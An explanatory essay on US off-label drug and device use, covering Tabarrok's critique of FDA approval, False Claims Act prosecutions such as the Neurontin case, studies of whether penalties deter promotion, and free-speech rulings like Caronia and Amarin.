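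Fen-phen was a combination of two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved each for short-term use but had never reviewed them together. In the 1990s doctors found that phentermine offset the fatigue that fenfluramine caused, and prescriptions for the pair rose sharply. In July 1997 the Mayo Clinic reported 24 cases of heart-valve disease in women taking the combination, and by September fenfluramine and the closely related drug dexfenfluramine were off the market.

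Tabarrok replies that doctors combine drugs all the time, usually safely, and that the FDA could not test every combination without delaying many useful treatments. Later research traced the valve damage to fenfluramine itself, which had been sold in the United States since 1973. Off-label prescribing of the combination mainly increased the number of people exposed to it. A trial of the combination might have revealed the damage, but so might better monitoring of fenfluramine alone.

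### Treatments that doctors discovered

Many good treatments began off-label. Propranolol was first approved for irregular heart rhythms. Doctors noticed that it also relieved angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, in patients who had both conditions, and then that it prevented migraines in patients who also had them. The FDA approved it for migraine in 1979, after many years of off-label use. Doctors treating AIDS patients made an antibiotic combination, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the standard treatment for a type of pneumonia long before its label included that use.

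DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel (2006) traced new uses for drugs that the FDA had first approved in 1998 and found that practising clinicians had discovered more than half of those uses, independently of drug companies and university research. This is strong evidence that a ban on off-label prescribing would cut off a major source of ideas. The study doesn't show how many of the new uses helped patients, or how many other ideas doctors tried and quietly dropped.

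The FDA took nearly seven years to add shingles to the label of acyclovir, an antiviral it had first approved in under ten months. Tabarrok also cites research showing that a leading compendium recognised new uses an average of two and a half years before the FDA approved them. But that average covers only uses the FDA eventually approved, so it leaves out those that a compendium accepted and trials later discredited, such as the anaemia treatment.

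### Stents, bone protein and surgical film

The figures for devices come from studies of single products. A drug-eluting stent is a small mesh tube that holds a heart artery open and releases a drug to keep it from narrowing again. The first reached the American market in 2003, after trials in patients with fairly simple blockages, but cardiologists soon used them for more complicated blockages. *A Comparison of Bare-Metal and Drug-Eluting Stents for Off-Label Indications* (Marroquin, Selzer and colleagues, 2008) found that about half of the American patients with drug-eluting stents in its registry had received them off-label.

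The same researchers compared these patients with others who had received older bare-metal stents for similarly complicated blockages. After a year, the patients with off-label drug-eluting stents had no higher adjusted risk of death or heart attack, and fewer of them needed another procedure. This comparison is more useful than one with on-label patients, whose blockages were simpler, because it compares treatments available to the same kind of patient.

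Infuse, a bone-growth protein made by Medtronic, had a worse record. The FDA approved it in 2002 for one kind of operation to fuse vertebrae in the lower back. *Off-Label Use of Bone Morphogenetic Proteins in the United States* (Ong, Villarraga and colleagues, 2010) estimated from hospital data that at least 85% of the use of such proteins between 2003 and 2007 was off-label. In 2008 the FDA warned surgeons that using them in the neck could cause swelling that pressed on the airway. The agency had received at least 38 reports of complications over four years, but the complication rate can't be calculated from reports alone, since nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

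Both products had gone through premarket approval, but biliary stents took the easier 510(k) route. The FDA cleared them for holding open bile ducts blocked by cancer, and doctors commonly put them into arteries in the legs and other parts of the body. A stent for those arteries would have needed premarket approval, with clinical trials. The FDA knew about this use and required a label warning that the stents' safety and effectiveness in blood vessels had not been established, but doctors kept using them there.

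It is harder to establish whether the manufacturers planned this from the start. A former salesman accused Abbott of illegally promoting its biliary stents for use in arteries, but a Texas jury found for the company in 2016. The evidence is stronger for Acclarent's sinus spacer and AcroMed's bone screws, which show that some companies have sought an easy clearance for one use while intending another. Both cases came to light through litigation, so we can't infer much from them about how common the practice is.

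In other cases the new use comes later, when the original market shrinks. The FDA approved Seprafilm, a thin film that stops tissues from sticking together after surgery, for open operations on the abdomen and pelvis. As surgeons switched to keyhole surgery, sales fell. Between 2005 and 2010, according to the FDA, sales representatives from the manufacturer, Genzyme, taught hospital staff to turn the film into a slurry that they could squirt through a tube. The FDA lists Seprafilm among products that caused harm but describes no injuries from the slurry.

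### Does off-label use show that approval is unnecessary?

Tabarrok believes that off-label use calls the FDA's powers into question. He argues that if official proof of effectiveness is essential, it is odd to require it only for a drug's first use. If doctors manage well without it for later uses, perhaps they could manage without it for first uses too.

Tabarrok adds that the requirement leads to deaths because it delays good drugs and makes others too expensive to develop. He cites an estimate that American regulation prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade compared with looser systems abroad, while delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. He also notes that the United States, Spain and Britain withdrew similar shares of their approved drugs for safety reasons, about 3% to 4%, although Spain and Britain had approved more drugs over the same period. He thinks journals, expert panels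 and compendia judge new uses well enough, and faster than the FDA does. However, the estimates of delay describe the FDA of several decades ago, and Tabarrok mentions signs that its reviews sped up in the 1990s.

Doctors seem comfortable with the inconsistency. In an online survey of about 500 physicians, almost all opposed requiring proof of effectiveness for off-label uses, but most also opposed dropping that requirement for first uses.

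The prescribing data cast doubt on one of Tabarrok's main claims, that off-label uses "typically have extensive scientific support". Radley and colleagues found little or no support for 73% of off-label prescriptions, and the Quebec team found no strong evidence for 81%, though both studies appeared after his article. He could reply that he reserves the term "off-label" for uses that follow the accepted practice of a medical community, and classes the rest as improper prescribing. But that definition excludes many of the bad cases, and patients are still exposed to those when their doctors are free to prescribe off-label.

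The Quebec results do support a weaker version of Tabarrok's argument. Off-label uses supported by a randomised trial caused about as many side effects as on-label ones, so good evidence may protect patients whether or not the FDA has reviewed it. But doctors also prescribed drugs for uses without good evidence, and the journals and compendia that Tabarrok relies on didn't prevent this.

Off-label prescribing also takes place inside the approval system. Every drug in these studies had already passed a review for at least one use, which gave doctors a tested dose, a list of known side effects and some assurance about manufacturing. Tabarrok notes that companies seeking approval for a second use usually don't have to repeat the safety trials, because the first approval covered them. Good results from off-label use therefore can't show what would happen if companies could sell drugs that nobody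 had reviewed.

None of the large prescribing studies measured whether off-label drugs worked. To find out, researchers would have to test each use separately by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones, as CAST did.

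## 1996 to 2026: penalties for off-label promotion

Between 2004 and 2017, drug companies paid more than $15 billion to settle American charges of illegal off-label promotion (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing*, 2017). Researchers disagree about whether these penalties reduce off-label prescribing. In the most studied case, doctors eventually prescribed less of the drug but replaced it with others, some of which were also unapproved for the same condition.

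### The Neurontin case

In December 1993 the FDA approved Neurontin, the brand name of gabapentin, only as an addition to other drugs for epilepsy. Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, made the drug. The Department of Justice's press release *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004) lists the other conditions for which the company promoted it, including bipolar disorder, migraine, attention deficit disorder, restless legs and several kinds of pain. Warner-Lambert also promoted Neurontin as the only drug an epilepsy patient needed, a use that the FDA had specifically rejected. The company recommended it for bipolar disorder even after a study found that a placebo worked at least as well.

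David Franklin worked for Parke-Davis as a medical liaison, an employee who discusses the science of a drug with doctors. *Neurontin whistleblower case reveals off-label promo*, an article in the drug-marketing trade magazine MM+M, quotes a manager who wanted "Neurontin for everything" and did not want patients to give up on it before trying at least 4,800 milligrams a day. Franklin left soon afterwards and sued the company on the government's behalf in August 1996.

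Sales representatives raised off-label uses with doctors who had not asked about them, and some falsely told doctors that the FDA had approved those uses. Medical liaisons often posed as experts in a particular disease. The company paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" in Florida, in Hawaii and at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, where they did little consulting and listened to talks about off-label uses. It also paid doctors to let a representative sit in on patient visits and suggest Neurontin as a treatment.

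Warner-Lambert did some of its promotion through supposedly independent medical courses, where it had a large say in the topics and speakers. At least once, when a speaker planned to make unfavourable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that would bring out the drug's benefits.

Warner-Lambert chose not to apply for approval of any of the new uses, and cost was only one consideration. Neurontin's patent was due to expire soon, and the company hoped to replace the drug with a successor approved for both epilepsy and other conditions. If Neurontin were approved for those other conditions first, cheap generic copies could compete with the successor. The company therefore had a reason to keep these uses off the label while encouraging doctors to prescribe Neurontin for them.

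The strategy worked well commercially. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, bought $287,000 worth of Neurontin in 1994 and $43.2 million in 2002. Some of that growth would have happened without the illegal promotion. The Justice Department acknowledged this about off-label sales in general.

Franklin's lawsuit remained secret until January 2000, and the Justice Department formally joined it only shortly before the settlement in May 2004. By then Pfizer owned Warner-Lambert. Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to misbranding Neurontin by failing to provide adequate directions for use, and to shipping an unapproved new drug. Both offences were felonies because the company already had a conviction under the same Act. It agreed to pay $430 million:

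- a criminal fine of $240 million
- $83.6 million to the federal government for losses to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes
- $68.4 million to the states for their own share of the Medicaid losses
- $38 million to settle the states' consumer protection claims.

The last sum included $28 million for a programme, including national advertising aimed at prescribers, to correct the effects of the marketing, according to the Arizona Attorney General (2004). Franklin received about $24.64 million. Pfizer agreed to train and supervise its sales staff but could still sell to government health programmes, as California Healthline's *Pfizer Agrees To Settle Neurontin Whistleblower Lawsuit for $430 Million* reported.

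### How a sales pitch becomes a false claim

Off-label promotion breaks drug law, but it does not in itself cheat the government of money. To recover money, prosecutors use the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in the Civil War era to punish dishonest army suppliers. The Act penalises anyone who knowingly sends the government a false bill or causes somebody else to send one. In an off-label case, the argument runs as follows:

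1. A sales representative persuades a doctor to prescribe a drug for a use that Medicaid does not cover.
2. The doctor lawfully prescribes the drug for that use to a Medicaid patient.
3. A pharmacy fills the prescription and bills Medicaid.
4. The bill is false because it asks for money that Medicaid does not owe.
5. The manufacturer did not send the bill, but its promotion caused the pharmacy to send it.
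6. The manufacturer owes three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty.

If, hypothetically, a company's promotion led to 10,000 such prescriptions at $100 each, Medicaid would lose $1 million, and the company would owe $3 million in damages plus penalties.

Whistleblowers get 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, according to *FCA Enforcement Monthly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In the invented example, a 20% share of the damages would be $600,000. The whistleblower first files a complaint that is sealed from the public, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. Congress made such suits much more attractive in 1986, and off-label cases against drug companies began to multiply in the mid-1990s.

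Companies usually settle, so they rarely pay the full penalty that the Act allows. Warner-Lambert's plea agreement put the losses from its crimes at $150 million. The company paid $152 million to settle the Medicaid claims, about the same as those losses, although the Act allows triple damages. The criminal fine and consumer protection payments raised the total to almost three times the losses.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. In *Polansky v. Pfizer*, a case about the cholesterol drug Lipitor, a federal appeals court doubted that anyone in the chain had knowingly submitted a false claim, because doctors are allowed to prescribe off-label and patients and pharmacies are unlikely to know that a use is off-label. Mintz's *The Past, Present, and Future of Government Regulation of Off-Label Communications* (2017), a law firm's commentary, quotes the court's warning that Congress never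 meant the Act to be a "back-door regulatory regime".

Prosecutors have another way to show that a bill was false. In the Neurontin case they argued that Medicaid did not owe the money because the company had obtained the prescriptions through lies to doctors and illegal payments. This argument does not depend on what the pharmacist knew about the patient's disease, but it works only if the company did more than truthfully recommend an off-label use.

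### What the whistleblowers described

Much of what the public knows about off-label promotion comes from insiders. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) analyses 41 complaints from 55 whistleblowers, most of them sales representatives. The complaints concerned 18 cases that the Justice Department joined between 1996 and 2010.

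In 35 of the complaints, the company had allegedly promoted its drug for a different disease. The maker of Provigil, a drug for sleepiness caused by narcolepsy, allegedly promoted it for many other kinds of sleepiness. In 22 complaints, the company had allegedly expanded the approved use to cover, for example, milder disease or younger patients. The maker of a skin gel approved for fungal infections in people over 10 allegedly promoted it for babies with nappy rash. In 14 complaints, the company had allegedly promoted unapproved doses, which were usually higher and so sold more of the drug.

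Gifts and payments to doctors were the most common method of off-label promotion, described in 35 complaints. In 31, representatives allegedly misrepresented the evidence to doctors, often by showing them only the favourable studies. About half the complaints described company influence over doctors' continuing education, and about half described influence over journal articles, some of which the company had written and published under a respected scientist's name.

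Twenty-five complaints described attempts to hide the promotion. One company allegedly labeled documents about off-label uses "do not detail", meaning that representatives should not show them to doctors, but designed the labels to come off easily. Staff at several companies took the lawyers' warnings against off-label promotion as a way for the company to deny responsibility later. Another company, which sold a drug for a rare disease, allegedly set sales targets that its representatives could meet only through off-label prescriptions.

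Insurers' rules did not always stop the prescriptions either. Eleven complaints alleged that representatives encouraged doctors' offices to falsify billing codes. One whistleblower described a way to evade an insurer's requirement that patients try a competitor's drug first. The doctor would write prescriptions for both drugs at once, and the patient would ignore the one for the competitor's drug.

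No judge or jury tested these accusations at trial, and often several complaints concerned the same company. Since the sample contains only cases that the government chose to pursue, it cannot show how common such conduct was across the industry. It does help explain why regulators found the conduct hard to detect. Much of it took place in private conversations between a representative and a doctor, and few others could have reported it.

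### The large settlements

Settlements grew rapidly after Neurontin. The figures for the first two in the table come from the Department of Justice's *Eli Lilly and Company Agrees to Pay $1.415 Billion* (2009) and *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*, which concerned Pfizer. Wang and colleagues list the department's totals for the other three.

| Company and year | Total | Off-label promotion | Other matters in the total |
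|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly, 2009 | $1.415 billion | The whole sum, for the antipsychotic Zyprexa: $615 million criminal and up to $800 million civil | None announced |
| Pfizer, 2009 | $2.3 billion | A $1.195 billion criminal fine for the painkiller Bextra, and part of a $1 billion civil payment | Payments to doctors, within the civil part |
| Abbott, 2012 | $1.5 billion | Criminal and civil claims over the epilepsy drug Depakote | Not separated in the total |
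| GlaxoSmithKline, 2012 | $3 billion | Part of the sum, for the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin | Failure to report safety data and other alleged fraud |
| Johnson & Johnson, 2013 | Over $2.2 billion | Claims over the antipsychotic Risperdal | Not separated in the total |

The five payments total about $10.4 billion, but not all of that was for off-label promotion. GlaxoSmithKline's payment was the largest partly because it also covered a failure to report safety data. Legal Newsline's *Pfizer agrees to $2.3 billion settlement over off-label marketing* reported that Pfizer's civil payment also settled claims that it had paid kickbacks to doctors, and that six whistleblowers would share more than $102 million.

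The size of the penalty did not depend closely on the legal seriousness of the offence. Pfizer's subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony, misbranding with intent to defraud or mislead. Lilly pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor that requires no proof of intent, but still paid a fine and forfeiture totalling $615 million. In *Eli Lilly and Co. Agrees to Pay The Largest Ever Criminal Fine*, the lawyer Ellison (2009) considered this a bad sign for the industry.

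The more serious threat to a large drug company is losing its government customers. Lilly signed a compliance agreement, and the Department of Justice's *US v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2009) explains that the company could be excluded from Medicare and Medicaid for a material breach. But exclusion would deprive patients of the company's other drugs, so the government has good reason not to carry out the threat.

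Pfizer's record shows the limits of a compliance agreement. In 2004 it promised to detect and correct any future off-label marketing. Its 2009 settlement covered complaints about several drugs, including Lyrica, a relative of Neurontin that did not go on sale in the United States until September 2005. Any illegal promotion of Lyrica to American doctors must therefore have happened mostly or entirely after that promise.

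### A fine compared with a drug's sales

Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues (2011), in *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use*, put Neurontin's 2004 revenue at $2.72 billion, about $2 billion of it from off-label sales. The $430 million settlement was 21.5% of those off-label sales, or about 11 weeks' worth. It equaled about nine weeks of all American Neurontin sales, according to a trade report, The Pink Sheet's *Neurontin Settlement Of $430 Mil. Is High For Off-Label Case* (2004).

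Off-label revenue overstates what the company gained from the promotion, because the company had costs and doctors would have written some of the prescriptions anyway. If the company kept 80 cents of each extra dollar of sales, an invented figure, the promotion would have covered the settlement once it had produced about $540 million in extra sales over the drug's life. That is about 27% of the off-label sales in 2004 alone. The company also had years to earn the money before it had to pay.

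This does not prove that the promotion was profitable, because nobody knows how many of the sales it caused, and private parties who had paid for Neurontin were suing too. But Kesselheim and his colleagues understandably thought it would be hard to call a company irrational for continuing the promotion. They recommended much larger penalties, faster investigations and more prosecutions of executives. Zyprexa brought in $4.7 billion to $5 billion a year around the time of Lilly's settlement, so its sales could also cover the federal penalty in less than four months.

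According to *Study*, a trade news report from Fierce Pharma, Pfizer pointed to its increased compliance work after the Neurontin study appeared, and some executives said the prosecutions had made them more cautious.

### Neurontin prescriptions after the lawsuit

If prosecution deterred the company, off-label prescriptions should have slowed once it learned of the investigation. To test this, Kesselheim and colleagues examined almost 59,000 new gabapentin prescriptions for older people on low incomes in Pennsylvania and New Jersey between 1994 and 2005. They divided the period at three dates: Franklin's complaint in 1996, its publication in 2000 and the settlement in 2004. They used medical records from insurance claims to judge whether each patient's prescription was on-label.

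Off-label use of gabapentin grew much faster after the complaint than before it. While the case was secret, the quarterly growth in new users with psychiatric disorders rose by 10.6 per 10,000 people enrolled. Growth continued at about the same pace after the case became public. By the time of the settlement, about five times as many patients were starting the drug for nerve pain or psychiatric disorders as for epilepsy.

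New prescriptions fell only after the settlement, and they fell for approved uses too. The quarterly trend dropped by 14.9 new users per 10,000 for psychiatric disorders and by 2.9 for epilepsy. The psychiatric drop was about five times as large, but that group also had about five times as many new users, which suggests that doctors cut back by roughly the same proportion in both groups. They may have reacted to bad publicity about the drug without distinguishing between uses with and without supporting evidence. If so, some epilepsy patients may have missed out on a useful treatment.

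The settlement may not have caused the fall. Generic gabapentin arrived at about the same time, and late in 2004 the FDA approved two other drugs, Lyrica and duloxetine, for nerve pain caused by diabetes. Kesselheim and his colleagues found weak evidence that the settlement deterred off-label use and no evidence that the earlier stages of the case did.

Doctors' habits could explain why the investigation had so little effect. Doctors who had learned to use Neurontin could continue even if the company stopped promoting it, and articles the company had funded remained in the medical literature. Kesselheim and his colleagues cite a study of bipolar patients in Florida in which prescriptions fell when the insurer began to require advance approval, but not when promotion ended.

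*Intended and Unintended Consequences of the Gabapentin Off-Label Marketing Lawsuit* (Chace, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) found an earlier effect in a different group. The study followed 3,004 people with bipolar disorder who had both Medicare and Medicaid, most of them under 65. Two trials published in 2000 had already found gabapentin no better than a placebo for bipolar disorder. The study dated the start of the lawsuit's effect to March 2002, when newspapers began to cover the lawsuit.

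Gabapentin's share of these patients' epilepsy-drug prescriptions had been steady at 21% to 23%, but it fell to 15.4% by the end of 2005, a relative decline of 28%. Total use of epilepsy drugs still rose. Some of the growth was in lamotrigine, which was supported by trial evidence and was approved for bipolar disorder in June 2003, and some was in three drugs without good evidence for bipolar disorder. The combined share of those three drugs kept rising at the same rate until lamotrigine's approval. Chace and her colleagues concluded that doctors had not reduced off-label prescribing within this class of drugs.

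The substitutes also cost more. The researchers estimated that spending on epilepsy drugs for bipolar patients rose well over $200 million more than expected, about half the settlement. This estimate is rough because it extends results from some of the sickest patients to everyone with bipolar disorder. The study also had only 14 months of data before March 2002 and no comparison group, so the trials published in 2000 might have caused some of the decline.

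### Zyprexa and the average settlement

The Zyprexa case allowed a better comparison because states had responded to it differently. Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia joined the federal case against Lilly, twelve other states pursued only their own cases, and six did neither. Wang and colleagues compared new prescriptions in these groups, using records of privately insured adults from 2004 to 2011. Of 25,471 new users, 41% received the drug off-label.

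In the states that joined the federal case, new off-label use was falling by 1.8% a month before the January 2009 settlement and rose by 0.2% a month afterwards. In the states that took no action, it continued to fall slightly. The trend did not change significantly after the separate state settlements either, although those states had few patients. The earlier decline was probably due more to evidence of the drug's dangers, including the FDA's 2005 warning about deaths among elderly patients with dementia.

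Doctors across the country could read about the settlement, so a comparison between states would miss an effect that was equally strong everywhere. But the national trend did not turn downwards either. The timing is a more serious problem, because the government accused Lilly of promoting Zyprexa illegally between 1999 and 2005. If the company had stopped by 2005, the 2009 settlement could have reduced prescriptions only by changing the minds of doctors who already used the drug.

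However, a paper by Gentry, whose abstract Public Citizen published on its blog, estimated the average effect of several False Claims Act settlements and found that they significantly reduced off-label use. Gentry attributes the reduction to the lawsuits revealing information about whether a use is appropriate, which doctors otherwise find hard to get. An average across several drugs is a better guide to the policy's overall effect than one drug's history. Gentry's finding is also compatible with the Zyprexa result, since doctors may already have known about that drug's risks by 2009.

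The most valuable effect penalties might have is to deter other companies from starting such a campaign, but none of these studies can measure it. If a company saw Pfizer pay $2.3 billion and decided not to promote a drug off-label, that decision would not appear in the prescribing records for Neurontin or Zyprexa.

### Limits on sales visits

Some American teaching hospitals banned or restricted sales visits by drug representatives, known as detailing, or stopped doctors from accepting free samples. *Restrictions on pharmaceutical detailing reduced off-label prescribing of antidepressants and antipsychotics* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2014) studied the results at 31 academic medical centres between January 2006 and June 2009. It compared changes in antidepressant and antipsychotic prescriptions for children, who often receive these drugs off-label, at centres that introduced limits with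 changes over the same period at centres that did not.

Off-label prescriptions of promoted drugs fell by 11% after the limits began. This suggests that representatives had been encouraging unapproved uses in children, although they were not supposed to. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, pointed out that on-label prescriptions of these drugs fell as well, so the limits also reduced uses that the FDA had approved.

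At the same time, off-label prescriptions of drugs that representatives were not promoting rose by 34%, according to MM+M. If the two groups of drugs had started with equal numbers of off-label prescriptions, total off-label use would have risen by 11.5%. The actual change depends on the starting numbers, but doctors clearly did not go back to prescribing only for approved uses when the representatives left. The researchers suggested that doctors may not know which uses the FDA has approved, or may turn to off-label drugs after other treatments have failed. They also noted an innocent explanation for the 11% fall. The law allows representatives to answer doctors' own questions about off-label uses, and the representatives could no longer do so.

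In 2017 Larkin led a larger study of 25,000 doctors, 262 drugs and 19 hospital policies, which found a similar shift in overall prescribing. Prescriptions of heavily promoted drugs fell by 8.7% and those of other drugs rose by 5.6%, according to Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017). Larkin told Carnegie Mellon University that the study could not definitively prove cause and effect, but that the evidence was as strong as it could be without a randomised trial. These totals did not separate off-label from on-label use, so the study is better evidence that sales visits influence doctors than that limiting visits reduces off-label prescribing.

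### Enforcement since 2013

Free speech became a stronger defence in December 2012, when a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction in *United States v. Caronia*. The ruling did not immediately stop the large settlements. Johnson & Johnson agreed to one a year later, and RPM Report's *Risperdal Settlement Shows False Claims Act Prosecutions Still Have Teeth After Caronia* found no sign in it that prosecutors had changed their view of off-label promotion.

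Prosecutors later changed the kind of case they brought. Since 2015, most federal enforcement over drug promotion has been through civil cases under the False Claims Act, with criminal charges in selected cases, according to the law firm Skadden (2021). Off-label promotion has also become a smaller part of some settlements. When subsidiaries of the drug company Shire agreed to pay $350 million in 2017 over a skin substitute for diabetic ulcers, the settlement papers dealt mainly with payments to doctors and mentioned off-label promotion only in passing (Skadden, *Recent Settlements Suggest Off-Label Cases*, 2017).

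Even when the charge concerned improper uses, prosecutors often alleged something worse than off-label use. In 2020 Indivior, which makes the opioid-addiction treatment Suboxone, agreed to a $300 million civil settlement. Part of the settlement resolved claims that the company had promoted the drug to doctors who prescribed it unsafely and without a legitimate medical purpose.

The federal settlements that Morrison Foerster highlighted in November 2026 involved conduct other than off-label promotion. Two insurers settled claims that they had obtained excessive payments from Medicare. Three pharmacy chains settled claims that they had filled invalid prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Walgreens agreed to pay up to $350 million in April 2025, Walmart $50 million in August 2026 and CVS $315 million in October 2026. In the CVS case, the government alleged that low staffing and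 performance targets had pressured pharmacists to fill prescriptions without checking them. The pharmacy settlements hold the dispenser responsible for what it supplies, but they concern invalid prescriptions, not merely off-label ones.

In October 2026, the Justice Department also announced a new reward of $10,000 to $30,000 for whistleblowers whose information leads to criminal charges of healthcare fraud or of fraud against certain federal programmes. This is far less than Franklin's $24.64 million, but whistleblowers receive it when prosecutors file charges, whereas Franklin waited almost eight years for his money. The reward's priorities include hospices and home care, but not drug promotion.

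Some states have pursued drug companies after federal prosecutors refused to. In 2016 and 2017 an investor-backed group filed 11 federal whistleblower suits against 38 defendants, accusing drug companies of offering free nurse services and help with insurance claims to win prescriptions. The Justice Department declined to join the suits and later asked courts to dismiss those still pending, arguing that the services were lawful and benefited federal health programmes. Texas brought the same accusations under its own fraud law. AstraZeneca paid the state nearly $34 million in June 2026, and Gilead agreed to pay $45 million that October. Texas is now pursuing similar claims against Eli Lilly.

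The Texas cases concern inducements, not off-label promotion. But a federal decision to drop a case does not bind the states, so they could still sue a company for promoting a drug off-label. Eleven states that stayed out of the federal case against Lilly over Zyprexa won separate settlements of $13 million to $45 million each, equal to one to four days of the drug's sales.

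## 1998 to 2026: free speech and the ban on promotion

American courts have narrowed the ban on off-label promotion since 1998 but have not abolished it. Prosecutors can still use a company's truthful statements as evidence that it intends an unapproved use. If they have no other evidence, an appeals court may overturn the conviction.

The dispute arises because Congress restricted how sellers may promote their products but left doctors free to use those products off-label. A professor may lawfully tell a doctor that gabapentin works for diabetic nerve pain. If the manufacturer's sales representative repeats the professor's sentence, prosecutors can treat it as evidence of a crime, even if it is true. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects commercial speech, though less strongly than political speech, so companies ask why they may not truthfully describe a use that doctors may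 lawfully prescribe.

### Information for doctors and incentives for trials

Drug companies and the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal group that campaigns for free enterprise, argue that doctors need manufacturers' information about off-label uses because a manufacturer usually knows more about its drug than anyone else. A doctor who would prescribe off-label anyway could do so more safely after seeing the doses and side effects from the company's studies, which the label normally leaves out. The FDA partly agrees. In its 2025 guidance, it acknowledged that doctors may want such information when a patient has tried every approved treatment or has a disease with no approved treatment.

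The FDA's first concern is that doctors will act on weak or slanted evidence. Its guidance cites two systematic reviews which found that studies funded by a manufacturer tend to favour its product. It also notes that more than 95% of new drugs fail during development, so a promising early result is a poor guide to whether a treatment works. A patient who takes an ineffective drug may suffer side effects and miss the chance to take something better.

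The agency's other concern is that free promotion would remove the reason to run trials. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unapproved use earns a company $60 million if it can't advertise the use and $200 million if it can. A trial costs $30 million and has an even chance of success. If it fails, doctors abandon the use and the company earns nothing from it. Under a ban on promotion, running the trial is worth $70 million on average, slightly more than the $60 million the company would earn by skipping it. If the company could advertise without approval, it would earn $200 million without running the trial.

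This second argument is harder to answer, because it applies even when the advertising is entirely true. Disclaimers might stop doctors from being misled, but they would not produce the missing trial. The argument depends, however, on promotion being worth a lot to the company, and it is weak for old drugs, whose makers seldom pay for new trials even with the ban in place.

### Four defeats for the government

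Courts usually judge limits on commercial speech by a test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about an electric utility's advertising. Speech qualifies for protection if it concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. Truthful off-label promotion generally qualifies because off-label prescribing is lawful. To restrict speech that qualifies, the government must show that it has a substantial interest in doing so and that the restriction directly advances that interest and goes no further than necessary.

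*Washington Legal Foundation v. Friedman* (1998) concerned FDA policies that limited how manufacturers could send doctors journal articles and textbooks about off-label uses, and how far they could influence medical courses on the subject. A federal judge in Washington agreed that the government had a substantial interest in getting companies to seek approval for new uses, and that the policies advanced it. But he ruled that the limits went further than necessary, since the FDA could instead make companies disclose that a use was unapproved and that they had a financial interest in it.

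On appeal, the FDA said that its policy on courses and a 1997 law on sending out articles did not themselves prohibit any speech, and only offered a *safe harbour*, a set of conditions under which the agency would not use a company's communications against it. The appeals court decided that this left no constitutional dispute to settle, and in 2000 it set aside part of the judge's order. The FDA has also issued its later policies on off-label information as safe harbours.

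*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned drug marketing based on prescription records, not off-label use. Drug companies bought records of what individual doctors prescribed so that their representatives could tailor their sales pitches. Vermont prohibited this unless the doctor consented, but allowed others to use the same records for purposes such as research. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened speech according to its content. Companies could then argue that courts should be more sceptical of any rule aimed specifically at drug marketing.

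The first major ruling against a prosecution for off-label promotion came the next year in *United States v. Caronia*. Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a strong sedative approved for certain symptoms of narcolepsy. A doctor cooperating with investigators secretly recorded him recommending it for other conditions, including fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to sell a misbranded drug, a misdemeanor.

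The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned the conviction by two to one. Prosecutors said they had used Caronia's words only as evidence of the drug's intended use, but the majority did not believe them. According to the First Circuit's later account, the prosecutors had relied solely on his statements to prove his guilt and had repeatedly told the jury that promoting the drug off-label was criminal. The trial judge had also told the jury that representatives were prohibited from off-label promotion.

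The majority found that the government had punished Caronia for speaking, so it applied the *Central Hudson* test. It reasoned that keeping truthful information from doctors did not directly advance the government's aims when doctors remained free to prescribe off-label. It suggested alternatives, including disclaimers, caps on off-label prescriptions, and a ban on especially dangerous off-label uses. The stricter suggestions would limit doctors instead of sellers, and Congress has avoided limiting doctors since 1938. Judge Livingston dissented because she thought the speech had served only as evidence, and doubted that prosecutors could ever use promotional statements under the majority's approach.

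*Amarin v. FDA* (2015) extended the reasoning of *Caronia* to a company that had not been charged. Amarin made Vascepa, a purified fish oil approved for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. It had run a successful trial in people whose levels were lower but still high despite treatment with statins. The FDA refused to approve that use because other research had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevented heart attacks. Amarin still wanted to tell doctors about the trial and sued for permission. A federal judge in New York, bound by *Caronia*, ruled that if the company's promotion was truthful and not misleading, "such speech may not form the basis of a prosecution for misbranding".

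Amarin's later history is some evidence against the FDA's fear about incentives. The company completed a much larger trial, which found fewer heart attacks and strokes among patients taking Vascepa, and in 2019 the FDA expanded the label. But Amarin had begun that trial years before the ruling, so the case doesn't show whether a company already free to promote a use would start such a trial.

### How Acclarent sold Stratus

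In *U.S. v. Facteau*, an analysis of the court decision, the lawyer Tyler writes that this case about the sinus device Stratus was the first off-label promotion case in which the government overcame a free-speech defence. Acclarent had built Stratus to deliver the steroid Kenalog but got it cleared as a saline spacer.

The company had planned this mismatch. Its chief executive, William Facteau, approved a plan to seek clearance first for the saline spacer and later for drug delivery. The application compared Stratus with an older stent that held open a neighbouring sinus. The saline ran straight out of the balloon, and there was too little of it to help patients much even if it had stayed in.

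The jury convicted the executives of selling the device for the second use without the second clearance, not of seeking clearance in two stages. In 2007 the FDA turned down Acclarent's request to change the instructions and warned that adding a drug might turn Stratus into a "combination product", which the agency reviews as both a drug and a device. That September a company committee approved a plan to market Stratus for use with Kenalog, knowing that the company still lacked clearance for that use. After the FDA halted Acclarent's first clinical study, the company began a second, which stopped in July 2009 after reports of adverse events. By then Stratus had been on sale for about a year.

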